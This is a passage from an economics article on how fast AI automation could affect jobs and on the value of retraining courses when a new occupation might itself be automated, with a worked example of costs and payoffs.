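Unemployment is still low at the end of 2026, and the job market does not look like either a broad slump or a permanent decline. That is weak evidence about the next few years, because AI agents could do very little of this work until recently. Dynan and colleagues decline to put probabilities on their scenarios. A broad shock lasting several years seems plausible enough to prepare for, especially if companies wait for a downturn to automate. A permanent fall in demand for workers is harder to judge, because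 it depends on how well machines learn physical and personal work and how much people will pay to deal with a person.

### Retraining for a job that may go next

Fast progress is a particular problem for retraining. Someone who started a two-year course in October 2025 was little more than halfway through when the best score on the index reached 41.3%. The college had planned the course even earlier, based on what employers wanted then. The economist Betsey Stevenson, of the University of Michigan's Ford School, worries that entry-level jobs will disappear much faster than society can train people for new ones.

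A shortage of workers today doesn't guarantee a safe career. Shortages push up pay, which gives software companies more reason to automate the work. Too many people can also retrain for the same job. If hundreds of thousands of office workers learned to drive trucks, truck drivers' pay would fall even if driverless trucks never arrived.

Even a moderate risk of automation greatly reduces the value of a course. The average course in the American trials would cost the agent about $7,500 in lost income and add $1,000 a year to her pay. If her new occupation were safe for the 20 years until she retired, she would earn an extra $20,000. If there were a 10% chance each year that software took over the work, she could expect only about eight years of extra pay, or $8,000, and would barely break even. A good sectoral programme that raised her pay by $5,000 a year would still be worthwhile, since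 she would recover the lost income in a year and a half.

Dynan and colleagues favour courses short enough for people to retrain again later. But a fund that paid for only one course per person would encourage people to choose long ones. It could instead give the agent an allowance to spend over several years, so that she could take a 15-week course now and still afford another if software took over her new job too.
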